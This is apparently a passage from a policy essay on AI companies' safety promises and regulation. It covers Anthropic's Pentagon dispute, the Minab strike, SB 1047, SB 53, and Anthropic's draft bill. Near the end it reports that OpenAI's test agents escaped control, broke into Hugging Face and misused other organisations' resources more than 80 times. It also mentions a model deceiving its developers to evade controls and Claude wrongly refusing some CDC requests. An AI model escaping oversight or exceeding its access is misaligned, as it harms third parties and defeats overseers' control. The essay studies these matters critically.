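Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority's definition does seem too broad. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning would cover OpenAI and Google.

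The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the clause. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion because the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position. The timing can't show which explanation is right, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised it in the same statement.

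But Judge Lin also had the memo justifying the designation, in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also had an email he sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, saying that they were "very close" to an agreement, which would be odd if he believed Anthropic might sabotage a war.

Either account supports the view that keeping its promise harmed Anthropic. The Washington ruling arguably supports it more strongly because, according to that court, Anthropic lost the business specifically for refusing to give up its limits.

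Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

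### The government's case

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on military use, whether or not the military wanted to do what Anthropic forbids. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Washington judges agreed that in a republic the president and the defence secretary must balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

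The Pentagon also worried that commanders could not know in advance whether a system would do what they asked, because words such as "mass" and "autonomous" are open to dispute. Michael stated in the California case that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, based on press reports that Anthropic gave the court.

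These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Judge Lin said it was free to do. But they do little to justify Hegseth's announcement, which barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work such as writing invoices. The evidence that Anthropic was unreliable was thin. Nobody at the company had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter models already in military use, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes.

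Michael has since described the limits as much wider than they were. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management" (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His description is hard to reconcile with RedState's account that Anthropic allowed weapons development, or with Judge Lin's finding that the company had insisted on keeping only two restrictions.

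The disagreement about principle is harder to resolve. Elected governments have a much better claim than companies to decide how an army fights. But an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the limit to a law that Congress wrote before AI could search everyone's records at once, and the government interprets that law itself, often in secret. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei said one form of it is legal. If Amodei is right, the clause would have permitted something the Pentagon said it did not want to do.

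### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, so losing the contract alone would have done it little financial harm.

Taken literally, Hegseth's order could have shut Anthropic down, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are both military contractors. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

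Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, before most of this damage could happen. In November Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors while the other designation was still in force. The refusal therefore did little harm for a company of its size. But when Amodei refused, he knew what Hegseth had threatened and could not know how the courts would rule, so it is fairer to judge his decision by the risk he took than by the harm that followed.

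### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States went to war with Iran, and American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing about 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

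The military was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system grew out of the project that Google's staff had protested. The Next Web (2026) reported that Claude was running on the platform at the time.

The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, but officials described it to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Maven then recommended the site as a target. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff had relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and the order for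 an overwhelming first assault had left less time for checks. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

None of this establishes what Claude did. It might have summarised reports about the site, ranked the site among other targets, or played no part. People using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake.

In June Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he did not know how the military had used the models, because Anthropic has no access to that information. He also said the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed that principle.

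Amodei's two statements are consistent only if he was relying on the military's account. Senior officers say that people made the final decisions, and the available reporting supports this. If they did, he is right that the strike did not cross Anthropic's limit, which covers only weapons that take people out of those decisions entirely.

This also shows how narrow the limit is, because an officer would satisfy Anthropic's rule whether they approved a target after ten seconds or after a day of checking. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people would have been working in parallel, so we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on the school.

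Amodei justified the limit by saying that AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and that mistakes would endanger civilians. The same danger exists when people approve an AI system's recommendations without checking them properly. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still fail to protect civilians, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. A better limit would also have specified the checks a person must make before approving a target, although the Pentagon would have objected to that even more.

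### Limits that the company cannot check

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's military limits were purely contractual. The company can't see the military's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model once the military has it. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't access them, so it would probably have learned from press reports if the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance in 2025.

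Such a limit can still do some good. Military lawyers and contractors generally follow contracts. An official who objects to a secret programme has a stronger case if the programme breaches a signed agreement. If the breach becomes public, the company can sue or stop supplying new models. The Pentagon was determined to remove the clauses, which suggests that it expected them to constrain somebody, though it may have cared mainly about the precedent.

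Anthropic could instead enforce a limit by training Claude to refuse forbidden work. The limit would then apply even when nobody was monitoring Claude's use, but it would also give the company the influence over military operations that the Pentagon feared. Claude might refuse legitimate work by mistake. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

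Inspectors with security clearances could check compliance without giving the company a veto. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, could review Claude Gov's risk scores and a sample of the prompts behind them, then report any breach to Congress. Anthropic kept its limits in the contract, but until someone checks, it can't say whether the military observed them.

### Why Google's pledge ended and Anthropic's limits lasted

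Google's pledge was far broader than Anthropic's terms. It ruled out weapons in general, while Anthropic's terms allow much work that Google's staff would have protested against in 2018. A narrow promise is easier to keep because it conflicts with fewer contracts. Google could also edit its pledge at any time, since it was a statement on the company's own website. Anthropic's limits were already in its agreements, so the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and Anthropic had to agree or refuse in public.

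Staff mattered at both Google and Anthropic. Google made its pledge as a concession to protesting employees, but by 2025 it had shown that it could fire protesters without serious harm to its business. Anthropic's own leaders defended its limits, telling the Pentagon that removing them would "erode the very purpose" for which they had founded the company. They had also recruited people partly by appealing to such principles, so they might have lost staff if they had given in. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, which suggests that the limits were popular across the industry.

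The companies' customers gave them different incentives. Google wanted to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and governments are among the largest buyers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still keep most of its market if the courts stopped the wider boycott.

What a company stood to lose explains less than one might expect about whether it kept its promise. Google dropped its pledge when no government was publicly threatening it, while Anthropic kept its limits under the most serious threat that any American AI company had faced. Keeping the pledge would have lost Google business gradually, through contracts it could not bid for, and no single refusal would have made headlines. A company can more easily give up a principle under that kind of pressure than in response to a public ultimatum.

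Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons may next come under the slower kind of pressure. It applies only until AI is reliable enough, and Amodei has not said how reliable that is or who would decide. As models improve, Anthropic could conclude that they are reliable enough around the time a large defence contract depends on that conclusion.

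## Public calls for regulation and private lobbying

AI companies have promised to regulate themselves, and have also asked governments for laws. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability, and withdraw the licence from any company that broke its safety rules. A company gives up nothing by making such a call until a legislature drafts a law, so letters to legislators, draft bills and political spending are better evidence of which rules it would accept.

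### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI lobbied the European Union for lighter rules eight months before Altman testified, as Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The EU was writing its AI Act, which imposes strict duties on "high-risk" AI, and some drafts would have counted general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI told officials in a seven-page paper that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for a risky task, not on the often larger companies that build the models.

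A later draft dropped the wording. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for", as International Business Times reported. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gave OpenAI only part of what it asked for, because it places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

OpenAI's two positions are compatible. In May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, proposed strict oversight for future systems while exempting weaker models. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* made the same distinction in late 2025, calling for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most uses of AI at about that year's level of capability. But this position is also convenient for the company, because the strict rules would apply only to products that nobody is selling yet. It became harder to maintain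 once a legislature proposed binding rules for the next generation of models.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Early versions would have let the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred.

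Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main requests were to:

- let the state act before a catastrophe only if a company had no safety plan, lied about its plan, failed to carry it out, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk
- have courts consider the quality of the plan when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the company had taken reasonable care
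- drop a proposed state agency for frontier models
- drop rules that would have made cloud providers check the identity of large customers.

Anthropic argued that safety practice was still changing too fast for detailed rules, and that the threat of liability would push companies to write good plans. A well-known weakness of relying on liability is that a company can lose only what it is worth. A company worth $10 billion therefore has too little reason to prevent $100 billion of damage.

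Legislators accepted many of the changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the amended bill the same day, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

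### Bad drafting or no regulation

Any company that opposes a bill can say that it supports regulation but not this bill. The claim is believable if the company names the clauses it objects to, offers replacements that would still bind it, and supports the bill once legislators accept them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, does most of this as an outside lawyer. He calls a House draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress removes its sweeping override of state laws. A company that opposes regulation itself tends to find a new objection when the bill changes, or to prefer that a different legislature act, one that isn't about to.

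Anthropic mostly met this standard on SB 1047, although the replacements it proposed weakened the bill and its final support was lukewarm. OpenAI did not meet it. A company can reasonably prefer a federal law, but it should then push for one of similar strength. In March 2025 OpenAI instead suggested to the White House that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws.

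OpenAI's position changed in 2026. In June it published a federal blueprint based on what it called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require companies to admit outside evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, a goal OpenAI had held since at least 2025.

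### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national AI policy in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier AI.

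Meta put $65 million into politics and later withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An affiliated committee spent about $450,000 supporting Bores.

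Brockman gave his own money, so his donations aren't evidence of OpenAI's policy. But legislators who saw OpenAI's president help fund attacks on a politician who wrote a safety law had good reason to doubt the company's own calls for safety laws. When OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode hoped it would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin for documents, including his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode.

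Anthropic also spends money on ordinary business interests. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in a year promoting data-centre construction in California, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* publicly opposed any override of state laws unless Congress passed a law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to a few congressional offices.

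The draft would have required frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and assess the companies periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

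To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model at all.

The draft would also have replaced state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* noted. Those rules make up much of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Anthropic was proposing to override most of the RAISE Act, the law Bores was known for, eight months after its money had helped to defend him.

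### The critics and Anthropic's answer

The most serious objection concerned the power to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer. The draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of letting the model run. It was also written to prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

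Critics also objected that evaluators needed no licence. Bullock expected evaluators to compete for customers by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

The draft had some defenders. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other frontier developers had, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Even Mowshowitz considered it a big improvement that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. His claim that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything was less fair, because by Anthropic's account companies would have had to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. But the government would probably have struggled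 to show a judge that the agents were about to cause $1 billion in damage.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. He said the draft's damage threshold came directly from California law, and that Congress might not pass any bill that left state powers untouched. He agreed that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said Anthropic would look at how to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

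Mowshowitz objects that negotiators normally open by asking for more than they expect to get. If this was Anthropic's opening request, it would presumably have accepted less.

Anthropic had reason to fear a government with flexible powers. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Bullock suggests that someone who took safety seriously but distrusted the president might well weaken the powers a president could most easily abuse. This explains why the draft required a judge's approval and didn't let the department write rules. It doesn't explain the clause against suspensions by states, because the president doesn't control the states. Eight states were already trying to use this power by asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate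 safeguards.

A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. But Anthropic (2026) had listed "evaluator licensing" in that framework among the things federal law should do, and the draft didn't include it. Bores found the draft weaker in places than both the framework and existing state laws. The bill was not strong enough to override state law under the condition Anthropic had published in June. Without the leak, the public would have known only the stricter position, though the secrecy isn't evidence of bad faith, since companies routinely show drafts to legislators in private.

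### The call for a slowdown

The leak came a month after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies give permanent outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* recounts.

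Most of this support, like the companies' earlier offers to pause, depends on competitors joining and on someone verifying that they have. Governments would also have to permit the agreement (Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law), and the most ambitious version, a full pause, would require China to join.

On 30 November Amodei and Altman each published a further essay. Amodei's was much closer to a bill, and much stronger than the one his company had been circulating:

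| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, audits, incident reports and suspending models | States free to go further in most areas |
| Stopping a model | A judge decides, if catastrophe is imminent | The government can block models it considers unsafe |
| Evaluators | Registered firms that the company pays | Evaluators inside the company, with employee-like access |
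| Pace | No industry-wide limit | A wait before new models help to build stronger ones, and no further advance until safeguards catch up |

He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the law. He asked Congress to pass three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or Amodei may always have wanted more than his lobbyists thought Congress would pass. Anthropic's next draft bill should show which of the essay's provisions the company will ask for in legal language.

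Altman and Brockman asked much less of government in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a series of thresholds that developers could pass only by showing that their safeguards were adequate. The essay named no law and nobody to enforce the limits. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

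OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is hard to fake if an outsider chooses the text. But a company can make a model far more dangerous without improving its predictions, by training it to use tools or by running thousands of copies together. OpenAI would therefore use other tests as well. It also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

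Some legislators thought neither essay went far enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Cheap talk or the only rational offer

The payoff table for Larch and Alder, the two invented rivals, shows why a sincere company would attach conditions to an offer to stop. If Larch stops alone, it earns nothing. Larch can instead offer to stop on the condition that Alder verifiably stops too. It then earns 3 if Alder accepts and, if Alder refuses, the 1 it would have earned anyway. Verification matters because Alder could earn 4 by agreeing to stop and then secretly continuing.

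An insincere company might make the same offer. Suppose Larch expects to win the race and would lose $1 billion from a joint halt, but its offer earns it goodwill worth $50 million. If it sees a 2% chance that everyone will meet the conditions, the offer's expected cost is $20 million, so it is worth making. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $200 million, and Larch would do better to withdraw the offer. A conditional offer is therefore weak evidence of sincerity when its conditions are unlikely to be met. A company's efforts to make them more likely to be met are stronger evidence, because an insincere company would want the chance to stay low.

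By that standard, the record is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside evaluators, who would be needed to verify any agreement. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says they haven't received the full access of an employee. OpenAI supports a bill that would require evaluators everywhere, and Musk proposed that rivals, including Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. But Anthropic's draft bill contained no way to slow the industry, and Cimino said the company was still working out whether such ideas could become law. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small sacrifice, but the company made it without waiting for anyone else.

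The conditions would be hard to meet even if every company were sincere. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the SALT agreements, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the data centre could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

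The same article finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. It cites a model of a two-sided race in which the side that is behind keeps going at full speed until its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't change that. Export controls could still help, since a country with a longer lead can pause for longer, but they do nothing to persuade China to join a pause.

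### Whether regulation would protect the leading companies

Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation can favor large companies over small ones, since an audit that costs $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

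The charge fits some of the companies' requests better than others. Amodei wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. That would protect the public from copies without safeguards, but also Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Google and Microsoft argued in Brussels for an approach that would have moved the strictest duties onto their customers. The charge fits SB 1047 less well, because the bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Few small companies had much to fear from it, and the largest ones opposed it.

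The laws that legislatures have passed also suggest that the industry has influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Legislators may have given in to lobbying or preferred rules that companies had already shown to be workable.

The 60-to-90-day wait is the hardest request to explain as self-protection. It would delay whichever company had just built the most powerful model and give its rivals time to catch up, and Anthropic expects to be that company at least some of the time.

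## Laws and outside checks on company promises

While Congress considers federal bills, California already requires large AI developers to follow their own safety policies. The requirement comes from SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

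A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the danger that a model used internally gets around oversight. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what a company must do when a model crosses one. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

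Large developers must also publish a report on each new model, with a summary of their risk assessments, by the day of release. Google's White House pledge had no such deadline, and the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Developers send their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public can't see them.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Executives who have convinced themselves that a model is safe speak in good faith, but their statements may still be unreasonable, so self-deception isn't a complete defence.

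Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if someone was hurt or the damage was catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents aren't known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if it fell under the deception rule. Lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to provoke deception or only to measure hacking.

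### The price of a violation

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, which was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its revenue has grown since. In the payoff table for the invented rivals Larch and Alder, Larch gained $1 billion by continuing, whatever Alder did. The penalties would exceed that gain only if Larch committed more than 1,000 violations and paid the maximum for each.

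A lawsuit would also bring a company bad publicity and might expose its internal documents, so the deterrent is stronger than the fine alone. But legislators had considered a stronger law. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require audits.

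### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to act. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously through an internal channel, and must normally share the reports with their directors every quarter.

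These protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical incidents, and they don't extend to conversations with journalists or outside researchers. So they would have been little help to Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed after questioning their contacts with outside safety groups.

A company can offer more than the law requires. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a procedure for Anthropic's staff to report suspected breaches of the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

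### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required yearly outside audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

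Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most advanced models, and the Code's safety chapter sets out one way to meet them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Final text published in July 2025 |
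| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Adopt it and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | The company describes what it does | The company describes what it does | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

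For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, enough to affect a launch decision. New York's main advantage over California is that its financial regulator has a new office, which has broad power to write further rules.

Both state laws could be short-lived. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place.

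### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic supported SB 53, and in December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI models; and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers for these dangers and describes the company's approach to safeguards, model weight security and incident response. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the promise to pause, would remain voluntary.

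Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, objects that the law now binds Anthropic only to the thinner document, its compliance framework. By Gallagher's account, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered this charge directly, but it has explained why it keeps two documents. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it wants to focus the policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". That is a sensible reason to put extra legal duties in a separate document, but it doesn't explain why the legal document should contain weaker commitments on the risks that both cover.

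Though thinner in other respects, the compliance framework covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons when it appeared. Anthropic dropped all three from its voluntary policy two months later.

Anthropic also wrote in December that, because of SB 53, commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". In February, it abandoned its promise to pause. This didn't contradict the December statement, which was about transparency practices, and Anthropic dropped the pause openly. Even if the pause had been in the legal document, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove it and publish its reasons, which is what Anthropic did anyway. But Anthropic could then have been fined if, before removing the pause, it had gone ahead with a model that required one.

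The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed in a Risk Report to be monitoring its models, the attorney general could sue, even though no law required that report.

### Why the law rewards vague promises

OpenAI published a separate compliance document in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June. Both companies may have had other reasons, but a law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to keep.

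Suppose an AI company called Larch has a framework that requires two weeks of outside testing for any model that scores above 60% on its biology quiz. If a model scores 66% and Larch releases it after one week of testing, the attorney general can prove a violation with only the score, the date testing began and the release date. If the framework instead promises "testing appropriate to the level of risk", the attorney general has to persuade a court that one week was inappropriate, while Larch's experts testify that it was enough. Larch's lawyers will prefer the second wording even if Larch intends to test every such model for two weeks.

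Raising the fine alone would make this worse. Larch might risk a $1 million fine to make a clear promise that customers and recruits could trust, but it would be much less likely to risk $1 billion. A large fine therefore needs to come with minimum requirements that companies don't write themselves. New York's regulator may be able to set some of these. Anthropic proposed another approach for SB 1047, in which a court would consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a catastrophe, and a vague plan would count against the company.

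### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major case over a frontier developer's safety practices relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

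Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out of those models the safeguards it builds into released ones. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

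OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

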